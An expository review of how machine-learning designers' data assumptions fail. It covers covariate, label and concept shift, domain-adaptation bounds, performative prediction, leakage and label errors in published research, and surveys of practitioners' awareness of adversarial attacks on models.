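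If the target patients are ill, like the source patients with the same readings, the cut-off of 70 misclassifies all of them, and importance weighting corrects this by moving the cut-off to 100. But if the relation between readings and illness has changed and the target patients are healthy, the original cut-off classifies them all correctly, and weighting makes every prediction wrong. The designer has the same data in both cases, so the data give no reason to prefer weighting to leaving the rule alone.

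A few outcomes from the target can show that rates from the training data don't hold there. If a doctor at D checks 30 patients with high lactate, A's figures predict about 14 cases of sepsis, but D's true rate gives about 6, a gap of roughly three standard deviations. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a more systematic check for models that already have outside test results. They reweight the outside patients to resemble the development patients. If the model then performs as well as it did internally, the different mix of patients explains the gap. If it still does worse, they suspect either concept shift or overfitting to the training data, which the check can't distinguish.

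### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds whichever kind of shift has occurred. For every rule h in a chosen family,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

Two rules in the family may disagree on a different share of source patients than of target patients. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these shares for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the family achieves.

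The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h\*. At the target, h's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the share of patients on whom the two rules disagree. That share differs between source and target by at most ½d. At the source, the rules disagree only when one of them is wrong, so the share there is at most the sum of their source error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

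The lactate hospitals can illustrate this with a family of three rules: always raise an alarm, raise one if lactate is high, and never raise one. Any two of these rules disagree on the patients with high lactate, on the rest, or on everybody, so ½d is the difference in the share of patients with high lactate. Between A and B, the difference is 34% − 17%, or 17 points. The best joint rule is never to raise an alarm, because fewer than half the alarms are correct and false alarms and missed cases count equally in this measure, a weighting no hospital would accept. The rule is wrong for 10% of patients at A and 17.6% at B, so λ is 27.6 points.

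| Target | Error of lactate rule at A | ½d | λ | Bound | Actual error at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, covariate shift | 11% | 17.0 | 27.6 | 55.6% | 19.6% |
| C, label shift | 11% | 5.6 | 12.0 | 28.6% | 10.2% |
| D, concept shift | 11% | 0 | 15.4 | 26.4% | 15.6% |

The bound holds every time, but a guarantee of "at most 56%" is useless to a buyer. In practice the bound would be even looser, because the designer has to estimate d from samples. Even for a single cut-off on one measurement, with 10,000 unlabelled patients from each hospital and 95% confidence, the theorem adds 19 points to the bound.

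The designer also cannot calculate λ from the data at hand. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls such terms nonestimable and notes that they usually require some labelled target data. At D, a designer who looked only at the other two terms would expect the error to stay at 11%.

A simpler theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues replaces λ with the average difference between the true risks in the two settings. At D this difference is 4.6 points, and adding it to 11% gives exactly the actual error. But they give the difference little attention because they "expect the labeling function difference to be small in practice". That is itself an optimistic assumption about data, and only measurement can show whether it is true of hospitals.

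### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* proves that any algorithm can fail when only one of d and λ is small, even if covariate shift holds and the risk for given measurements never changes. In either case, for every algorithm and any number of labelled source records and unlabelled target records, there are settings that meet the conditions but in which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half the target patients.

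Two laboratories can illustrate the construction for a small d. They report the same substance over the same range, but one prints only odd final digits and the other only even ones. Cut-off rules can barely separate the two sets of readings, so d is tiny. No reading occurs at both laboratories, so the risk at a given reading cannot differ between them, and covariate shift holds automatically. Everyone with an odd reading is healthy. Those with even readings could all be healthy or all be ill, and their unlabelled records would be identical in either case. Whatever rule the algorithm produces, its error rates in those two cases add up to 100%, so one is at least 50%.

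These theorems rule out any general guarantee that relies only on covariate shift and unlabelled target data, including any for importance weighting. They do not rule out success when d and λ are both small, but ordinary training on source data already works in that case. They also do not apply if the designer has labelled records from the target.

A designer could reasonably assume that patients with nearly equal readings have nearly equal risks, which would rule out the example where health depends on whether a final digit is odd. Some difficulties would remain, though. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of records required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of those records can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper to collect.

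### Models that change their own data

In the results so far, the target distribution existed before the model was deployed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. Its main tool is a function D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters θ.

Perdomo and colleagues use lending as their standard example. A bank predicts each borrower's risk of default and charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes default more likely. In a hypothetical case, a group of borrowers defaults at a rate of 10% plus half the predicted risk. The bank first predicts the historical rate of 10%, and 15% default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The next round gives 18.75%. The predictions approach 20%, where prediction and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model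 that has reached this point performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

They prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is an upper limit on how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. The loss is the penalty that training minimises; γ is a lower limit on how sharply it curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time. When ε is at least γ/β, Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining never settles.

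An alarm with a threshold can violate the condition. Suppose doctors treat a group of patients whenever the predicted risk is 50% or more, the treatment always works, and everyone left untreated falls ill. If the model predicts 100%, the doctors treat the group and nobody falls ill. The retrained model then predicts 0%, so the doctors stop treating, everyone falls ill, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A tiny change in a prediction near 50% reverses the outcome, so no finite ε satisfies the condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice wherever decision-makers act on thresholds.

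A stable model can still perform poorly. At the stable prediction of 20%, the bank's forecast is accurate, but the bank itself causes half the defaults, and its average squared error is 0.16. If it had predicted no risk and charged everyone the lowest rate, 10% would have defaulted and the squared error would have been 0.10. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models lie close to the best one when the data depend weakly enough on the model. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model, when each is measured on the data it produces.

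The bank could handle the interest-rate effect by predicting risk separately for each rate, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. They consider it harder to handle applicants who change their payment habits to get a better score. They also point out that the basic theory assumes the data depend only on the current model, not on those deployed before it. Real borrowers' past defaults continue to affect them. Perdomo and colleagues used real financial records in their credit-scoring experiment but simulated the applicants' reactions, so the value of ε for an actual bank remains unknown.

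### Preparing for the worst distribution

A designer who expects some change but cannot say which may use distributionally robust optimisation. The designer first chooses a set U of distributions that the model might meet, and then selects the parameters θ whose worst average loss over the set is smallest:

minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[loss(θ)]

Suppose one rule is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and a second rule is wrong for 10% and 15%. Their overall error rates depend on the share of older patients:

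| Share of older patients | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Ordinary training at hospital A, where 10% of patients are older, picks the first rule. If U allows any share of older patients from 10% to 50%, the robust method picks the second, because its worst error is 12.5%, compared with 17.5% for the first. If the hospital's population never changes, the second rule's error is 3 percentage points higher than the first's. If the designer limits U to shares up to 20%, the robust method picks the first rule again and gives no protection at 50%.

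The set U can also omit the kind of change that occurs. Here it contains only changes in the age mix. If a new treatment makes the second rule wrong for 40% of older patients, its error at a hospital where half the patients are older is 25%, twice the supposed worst case. Enlarging U to allow any outcomes at all does not help, because every rule that gives definite answers then has a worst-case error of 100%, and the cautious choice is to give every patient a risk of 50%.

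### No free lunch

Designers have a serious defence of their assumptions, because nobody can learn anything without assuming some link between past and future. The no-free-lunch theorem, usually credited to David Wolpert, makes this precise. Suppose three yes-or-no measurements distinguish eight kinds of patient, each kind always has the same one of two outcomes, and a hospital's records cover five kinds. The other three can have eight different combinations of outcomes, all of which fit the records. Any prediction for an unseen kind is right in four combinations and wrong in four, so averaged over all eight, every algorithm is as accurate on the unseen kinds as a coin toss.

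*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a similar result for changing data. Designers often train a model on a learned summary of the inputs. If such a summary helps in one new setting, it does worse in infinitely many others than a constant summary that ignores the patient.

The defence is correct, but it only establishes that designers need some assumption to connect past and future data. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the i.i.d. assumption over others that do this, such as a small d with a small λ, a known label shift, or a limit on the share of older patients.

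There are better arguments for the i.i.d. assumption. If it holds, kinds of patient missing from a large sample are probably rare among future patients too, so not knowing about them matters little. It also gives tighter bounds. A test on 2,000 patients determines the error rate to within 2.7 points, while the weaker assumptions behind the Ben-David bound guaranteed only that the error was at most 56% for a rule whose actual error was 20%. This is a good reason for a theorist to assume i.i.d. data, but it doesn't justify a vendor quoting A's error rate to hospital B.

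*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* usefully proposes that an expert in the field should have a reliable sense of whether, and how far, an assumption holds. The i.i.d. assumption does poorly by this standard. A ward doctor probably knows that next year's patients will differ somehow, but can't turn that into an error rate. The doctor could sensibly judge a more specific assumption, such as whether older patients will exceed half of admissions. Safety engineers for autonomous vehicles already write down limits of this sort, which they call the operational design domain. According to Hodge and colleagues, nobody can assume that the safety guarantees hold once a vehicle leaves that domain, and it is difficult to detect when a vehicle has left it in complex environments.

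## What reviews of published research show about designers' assumptions

In 2006, Hand argued that researchers were overstating the practical benefit of new classification methods, which sort cases into classes such as good and bad borrowers. Much of his argument concerns optimistic assumptions about data. The journal printed replies from other statisticians alongside his paper.

### Hand's argument and the bank loans

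Hand begins by claiming that simple methods already capture most of what anyone can predict. For ten randomly selected datasets, he compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that adds up weighted measurements, with the best result he could find in the literature. On the Pima diabetes data, always guessing the more common class is wrong 35.0% of the time, the linear rule 22.1%, and the best method 19.8%. The linear rule therefore achieves 12.9 of the 15.2 percentage points available, or 85%, the lowest share in the ten datasets. Four of them show the range:

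| Dataset | Error when guessing | Linear rule | Best method | Share of gain from linear rule | Linear errors per error of best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Vehicle | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Heart Cleveland | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

Hand then argues that future cases often come from a different distribution than the training data. A complex method gets its extra accuracy by modelling fine details of the training distribution, and he expects those details to change sooner than the broad pattern that a simple method finds.

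Third, designers treat the definition of the problem as fixed. Lenders commonly say that a customer has defaulted after falling three months behind, but they might prefer four months if the economy changed. A model tuned closely to the old definition would then be tuned to the wrong one. Hand also cites his earlier work with Adrien Jamain, which found that most comparisons of classification methods treat all mistakes as equally serious.

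Comparisons between methods can favor the inventor's own, because inventors usually know how to get the best out of their method and have less practice with its rivals. Hand also warns, as Seldin does, that methods overfit popular public datasets.

Hand's best evidence for the second step comes from a major British bank's records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans between 1993 and 1997. Of these customers, 8.86% turned out to be bad borrowers. Hand trained a linear rule and a decision tree, which sorts customers by a series of questions, on the odd-numbered customers among the first 5,000. He then tested both on the even-numbered customers up to the 60,000th. The tree had the lower cost-weighted error at first, but its advantage began to shrink around the 40,000th customer.

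The bank can't be sure that a borrower is good until the two years are up. By the time it knew the outcomes for the first 5,000 customers, it would have been considering roughly the 40,000th, so it would have started using the tree just as the tree's advantage was disappearing.

This is a good demonstration, but it comes from one bank and one pair of methods, and Hand plots smoothed curves without margins of error. He also doesn't count how many researchers ignore changing populations. He says the same-distribution assumption is probably wrong more often than right, but makes clear that this is a suspicion, based on long experience with lenders.

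### Friedman's reply

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepts nearly all of Hand's premises but rejects the conclusion that progress was largely an illusion. He points out that on more than half of the ten datasets, the linear rule makes at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on Segmentation it makes nearly six times as many. If a machine that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail, however much of the possible improvement the machine has achieved.

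Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, grants that the ratio of errors may be the right measure for postcodes, where he imagines the data hardly change. Where the population changes quickly, he would put little trust in a drop in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, because a slight shift in the population could add more errors than the new method removed.

Friedman and Hand also disagree about whether simple methods hold up better when the population changes. Friedman points out that almost all modern methods have a setting that controls how closely the model fits its training data, so a designer who expects a change can choose a looser fit than the one that scores best on the usual tests. Older methods often lack this setting, and some fail completely when there are far more measurements than patients. Hand agrees, but replies that designers who don't suspect a change have no reason to adjust the setting.

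Friedman's argument about simple methods in general is stronger than Hand's, since an old method won't necessarily fit loosely enough. But he agrees with Hand about what designers assume. He writes that the academic community tends to overlook unrepresentative training data, although the problem is "probably well known to most practitioners". If so, designers are more optimistic than the people who use their methods. Friedman adds that changing populations are more of a problem in commerce than in science and engineering, where the laws governing a system tend to be more stable.

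Stine (2006), in *Comment*, objects that Hand gives few real examples of complex models failing, and then gives a relevant one himself. He helped a company build a model to identify promising job applicants. It took two years to learn which employees had succeeded, and by then the economy and the pool of applicants had changed. The company had also redesigned its application form to emphasise the questions that the model had found important, so the answers probably no longer measured the same things. The model passed the usual validation tests but disappointed in use. Stine doubts that any model would have worked well in these conditions, so his case supports Hand's argument about changing data but not Hand's preference for simple methods.

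Stine mentions statistical methods from the 1960s and 1970s for detecting such changes. Hand agrees that the tools exist but asks how often anyone builds them into a classification rule. Later reviewers of published research tried to answer questions like this by counting.

### What influential papers emphasise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They recorded every quality presented as desirable in more than 3,500 sentences. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. 68% of the papers did not mention any societal need, and 98% did not mention possible negative effects.

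These counts are only indirect evidence about data assumptions. A designer with no specific use in mind has no deployment data to compare with the training data, so has little reason to ask whether they differ. Researchers can also praise a method for generalizing when it has only passed a test on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

Birhane and colleagues did not set out to record whether authors stated or checked the i.i.d. assumption. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, so they would have missed a careful statement in the technical sections. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper contained, although they agreed well on which values were most common overall. Birhane and colleagues chose the most cited papers because these influence other research, and they acknowledge that such papers aren't a random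 sample. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers more of computer science but uses only abstracts, where authors are even less likely to discuss the limits of their data.

### Thirty papers on computer security

Security researchers have more reason than most to distrust their data, because attackers try to deceive the systems these researchers build. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers published over ten years at the field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for ten pitfalls, and a third helped settle disputes. When in doubt, they chose the rating more favourable to the paper.

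"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" reviewed 30 security papers for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem well, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. In 73%, the model had at least partly benefited from information it would not have in practice. More than half evaluated their system only in the laboratory, and more than half gave an inadequate account of how an attacker might exploit the learning method itself.

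The 90% figure is less damning than it looks, because some sampling bias is usually inevitable, according to Arp and colleagues, and the figure includes papers that dealt with part of the problem. But a paper that corrected the bias or narrowed its claims to allow for it counted as free of the pitfall, so most of the 90% had not done enough of either.

Only 22% of the pitfalls were discussed in the text. An author can know about a weakness and leave it out, so Arp and colleagues wrote to the 135 authors whose addresses they could find. Of these, 49 replied, representing 13 of the 30 papers. All agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and on average they admitted to 2.8. This weakens the case that authors left pitfalls out because they didn't know about them, though some may not have thought of a pitfall until they were asked. Authors who found the criticism unfair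 may also have been less likely to reply.

Arp and colleagues also measured how much one such pitfall matters for detecting malicious Android apps. Researchers often collect apps from several stores, and in one commonly used source, most of the harmless apps come from Google's store while most of the malicious ones come from Chinese stores. Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store. The first also contained 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, and the second contained 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store. They then trained and tested two existing detection methods on each dataset.

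| Method and source of malicious apps | Accuracy | Malicious apps caught | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, Chinese stores | 99.4% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Drebin, Google's store | 98.0% | 84.6% | 93.0% |
| Opseqs, Chinese stores | 97.2% | 88.3% | 82.2% |
| Opseqs, Google's store | 94.8% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

Drebin, a model that detects malicious Android apps, had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address of Google's store. When all the apps came from one store, Drebin missed about 15% of the malicious ones instead of 4%. Accuracy alone would hardly show this change, because ten in eleven apps were harmless and a program that never raised an alarm would be 91% accurate.

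The address of Google's store can't help identify malicious apps, so its prominence in the model is direct evidence of the fault. Some of the drop may still have another cause, since malicious apps that get into the store could be harder to recognise.

### Leakage

A model benefits from leakage when its training or test data contain information that would not be available in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort the ways this happens into three groups:

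- The researcher does not keep the test set fully separate. Some studies have no test set at all, while others contain duplicate records that end up on both sides of the split, or choose the most useful measurements by looking at all the data.
- The model uses an input that it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure.
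- The test set does not represent the cases that the claim is about. A study of tissue samples claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but its test set contained further samples from patients in the training set. Another, on autism, left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

They collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together found errors in 294 papers. Every review reported leakage. Their unpublished version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), had given a higher total, 329 papers from only 20 reviews, probably because they counted differently. The earlier total included all 30 security papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed and all 62 papers in a 2021 review by Roberts and colleagues of models that read medical images for signs of COVID-19. A later list on Princeton University's page of the same name counts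 only 22 and 16 of these, respectively. Arp and colleagues found that information had leaked into training in 73% of the security papers, or 22 of 30, so the revised total seems to leave out papers with other kinds of faults.

Of the 62 papers on COVID-19 models, 16 had leakage, so "62 of 62" would overstate how common it was. Their faults included a missing test set, duplicate images in the training and test sets, and an unrepresentative selection of patients. Duplicates are especially misleading because a model can score well on them by memorising.

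By May 2024, the Princeton list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. It grew because researchers reviewed more papers, so the growth doesn't show that leakage became more common. A single review of legal research contributed 156 papers, nearly a quarter of the total. The share of papers with errors ranges from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to 17 of 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Averaging these shares wouldn't give a rate for all research, because reviewers choose which fields and papers to examine and may well start where they suspect errors. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore present their total as a lower bound. They add that most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, which may contain more errors.

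### How leakage produced a lead in predicting civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code in research on predicting civil war from facts such as a country's income and form of government. Several papers had reported that complex models predicted it far better than logistic regression, an older standard method that estimates risk from a weighted sum of inputs. Two of these papers went wrong by mishandling a dataset with its missing values already filled in, and a third filled in missing values in its training and test data together.

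Filling in missing values can make a model appear accurate even when its input is unrelated to the outcome. In an invented example, a model predicts war from economic growth alone, and each record describes one country in one year. Growth has no connection with war, and half the records lack a growth figure.

1. The researcher fills the gaps before setting aside a test set. The software treats the outbreak of war as just another column and gives each incomplete record the average growth of records with the same outcome. By chance, the averages are 1.9% for war and 2.1% for peace.
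2. The researcher splits the records into a training set and a test set, both of which now contain many values of exactly 1.9% and 2.1%.
3. A decision tree can pick out single values. It learns that exactly 1.9% means war and exactly 2.1% means peace, and gives every other record the same middling risk.
4. In the test, the tree ranks a war above a peaceful year whenever at least one of the two records had a gap, which is true of three pairs in four. It ties on the rest, so its AUROC is 0.75 + 0.25/2, or 0.875.
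5. Logistic regression can only make the risk rise or fall steadily with growth. It is right when both records had gaps and no better than guessing otherwise, so its AUROC is about 0.63.

A forecaster doesn't know next year's outcome, so they can't use it to fill gaps in the data. If the researcher fills the gaps without using the outcomes, both models' scores fall to 0.5. The complex model led by about 0.25 only because it benefited more from the leak.

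Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the analyses. In a paper by Wang, the complex model's lead in AUROC over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01. In the other three papers with errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression once the leak was gone. The error in one of the four papers was to use inputs that stood in for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that complex models overfit more easily to the false patterns in these data.

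This is stronger evidence than a count of pitfalls, because correcting a specific fault removed the reported advantage. All four papers appeared in leading journals, and according to the 2022 version, nobody could have found the errors by reading them. However, Kapoor and Narayanan could check only 12 of the 124 papers their search found, because a paper had to predict civil war, use a test set, and share all its code and data. The four papers with errors were the only ones of the 12 that claimed an advantage for complex models.

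Even without leakage, a test set can be too small to support a paper's claim. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without any measure of uncertainty. One of them reported an AUROC of 0.85 from a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUROC.

These errors occurred in research that draws scientific conclusions from a model's accuracy, and none of the four models was a deployed product. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a company can catch a leak by first trying its model on a small scale. But they also mention one consequential application, predicting child maltreatment, in which leakage inflated performance estimates.

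### Wrong answers in the test set

Northcutt and colleagues reported in 2021 that the test sets of widely used datasets contain label errors, although people who rank models on public tests assume that the answers are right. Suppose 5% of the answers in a test of yes-or-no questions are wrong. A perfect model scores 95%, while a model that has learned the same mistakes in training can score 100%. Small differences between models near the top of a ranking may therefore be meaningless, and the worse model may even rank first.

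Tests for recent language models have a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check models' solutions to 500 programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and reported that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had selected those 138 because models often failed them, and such flaws should be most common among problems like these. The audit therefore established faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, but did not measure the error rate among the problems it left out. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them.

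Leakage makes models look better than they are. Faults like those in SWE-bench Verified make them look worse, even though the designers were still too optimistic about their data. Errors in a benchmark are therefore evidence that models are overrated only if the errors raise scores.

### Is practice improving?

Designers now audit and correct some of their own tests. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form for published research, in which authors argue that their test set is separate, their inputs are legitimate, and their test cases match the claim. They found that the form would have exposed all four errors in the civil war papers. But they knew about the errors when they filled it in, and an author who hasn't noticed a leak may give a confident wrong answer. Without the code and data, a referee can't check the answers.

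Measuring improvement would require reviewers to apply the same criteria to older and newer papers. The reviews on the Princeton list don't do this, but three of them looked at medical research and reported the same basic fault, the lack of a separate test set. The 2012 review found errors in 27 of 71 papers (38%), the 2023 review in 27 of 65 (42%), and the 2024 review in 3 of 15 (20%). The lower figure for 2024 is encouraging, but 15 papers are too few to show a real change, and the three reviews may have covered quite different kinds of medical study.

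## What surveys and interviews show about practitioners' assumptions

A hospital might do nothing to stop people from entering false values to get a particular sepsis score. Its staff may not know that people can fool a model this way (ignorance), or they may wrongly believe that the vendor or the IT department has dealt with the problem (misplaced trust). They may also know about the danger but judge an attack too unlikely to justify the expense of preventing it (accepted risk). Ignorance and misplaced trust are optimistic mistakes, but accepting a risk can be good management. The model is undefended in all three cases, so researchers have to ask people for their reasons.

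### How many practitioners defend their models

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently by adding the three government bodies that gave no usable answer.) Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

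These organisations should have been better prepared than most, since all had fairly mature machine learning projects and 22, including ten cybersecurity firms, worked in security-sensitive fields.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 unpaid volunteers who work with machine learning. They recruited first from their own contacts and then by messaging members of online communities, including one for users of a toolbox that tests models against attacks. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them. The sample therefore probably overstates how much practitioners know about machine learning security. Even so, only 29% claimed knowledge of attacks on machine learning, compared with 82% who claimed knowledge of machine learning itself.

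About 17% of the respondents rated an attack on their systems within 12 months as likely or very likely, and half rated it as unlikely or very unlikely. When asked whether anyone had already circumvented one of their systems, 17% said yes. But only five people described an attack on a model, three involving altered inputs and two involving training data. The rest mostly described data breaches or ordinary computer crime, or gave no usable details. Two of the five doubted that the problem was deliberate. In the most detailed case, a partner's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

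Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. They recruited them on the freelancing site Upwork and paid $89 per interview. Their advertisement did not mention security, so people interested in the subject had no special reason to reply. Nearly half had not heard of attacks on machine learning, and 20 of the 21 had not implemented a defence. Only one had tested a model for vulnerability to such attacks before release, and nobody monitored a model for them.

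Mink and colleagues chose participants for variety and did not try to estimate how common each belief is. Freelancers may also see little of what a client's own security staff do. Still, the study's result agrees with that of Kumar and colleagues, who found that only three of 25 organisations secured their models. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), earlier interviews by Boenisch and colleagues also found low awareness, because security came second to making the product work.

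Grosse and colleagues asked how likely an attack was, so these counts do not establish that practitioners expected their models to survive one. Someone who answered "very unlikely" may still expect the model to fail if attacked. People's explanations are better evidence of what they believe about the models themselves.

### How people explain it

Many of the security analysts whom Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch, three popular software libraries for building models, to be secure against attack. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts were relying on their experience with ordinary software, where a library from Google or Facebook has usually been tested for security. But a library without bugs can still train a model that a small change to an input will fool. One organisation that rented machine learning services from a cloud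 provider similarly expected the provider to make them robust.

Mink and colleagues found misplaced trust among practitioners who knew something about the subject. One engineer's company let outside customers send inputs to its models over the internet. The engineer was not very worried about adversarial inputs, believing that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to make one, but attackers can often construct them by sending queries and studying the answers. A manager in banking relied on the security team as the first line of defence, although clients could query the bank's models. Even if a security team keeps out intruders, a client who is allowed to send queries can use them to extract private data.

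The interviewers could recognise these beliefs as mistakes because they knew how each system worked. A questionnaire gives researchers much less to go on. Grosse and colleagues asked people who considered an attack irrelevant to explain why, and sorted the replies:

| Reason | Planted training data | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have no access to the data | 14 | 11 |
| The attack does not apply to our use | 9 | 10 |
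| Nobody would bother | 8 | 7 |
| We have some defence | 5 | 4 |
| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 | 3 |

Some of these reasons are good. One respondent's training data came from clinical studies the company ran itself, which makes outside tampering unlikely. But a questionnaire can't confirm that outsiders have no access. The engineer with the public connection could have given the same answer and been wrong. Five of the replies about altered inputs discussed training data instead, so those respondents had probably misunderstood the attack.

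To check the answers, Grosse and colleagues also included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data would delete the model after training. Respondents rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, so as a group they were not just agreeing with whatever they read. Some still reported high concern about it.

Several explanations in Mink and colleagues' interviews fit none of the three categories, because no one was responsible for defending the model. One participant called it the security programmer's problem, and another left it to the IT staff. A company can therefore leave a model undefended without anyone deciding to accept the risk.

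Other participants gave reasons that do suggest they had accepted the risk. One estimated that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Another said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model because it would lose money. But the interviewers had explained the attacks before asking about obstacles to defence, so some participants may have been weighing the costs for the first time. A written risk assessment from before the interview would be better evidence that someone had decided to accept the risk.

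Interviewers can therefore identify ignorance fairly reliably, and misplaced trust if they know the system. But it is hard to tell from either interviews or questionnaires whether someone accepted a risk at the time or justified it afterwards.

### The case for leaving models undefended

Researchers who attack models often compute gradients, which measure how much each small change to an input would change the model's output. They then make the changes that do the most damage. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals rarely do this because they have easier methods. If so, companies that put other threats first are responding sensibly to the attacks they face.

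Their main evidence comes from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector examines images of web pages and sends the ones it cannot classify with confidence to human analysts. In July 2022 it flagged 9,174 such pages, out of hundreds of thousands. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them, until they had found 100 that might be adversarial. The attackers had used simple tricks:

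- changing the style of the company's name (25 pages)
- blurring the logo (23)
- cropping (20)
- leaving out the company's name (16)

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove how an attacker made any given page. A bigger limitation is that they looked only at pages the detector classified with low confidence. If an attacker had used gradients to make a page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence, their sample would not have included it.

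They also point out that a model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's defence against spam checks whether a program is doing the posting, whether the account is genuine, and whether its activity looks normal. A model judges the content only after these checks. Blocked spammers typically cannot tell which check caught them, so they learn little from trying again. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders cannot see or query the models that detect intruders on computer networks, and cannot change one feature of network traffic without affecting others.

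This is a good defence of companies that ignore gradient attacks, but it gives little support to the belief that nobody will tamper with the data. Phishers do so routinely, and a blurred logo was enough to confuse a commercial detector. If crude methods work, the absence of sophisticated ones is not evidence that models are robust.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make the economic argument explicit. Let A be an ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a company gives up by making the model robust. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ, and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on anything else. The expected costs per input are

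ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp](1 − A + z)

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the robust model is worth having only when z, the accuracy it gives up, is less than pA, the share of inputs that are attacks times the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate, so losing even one percentage point is too much. Robust training can also require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which these formulas leave out.

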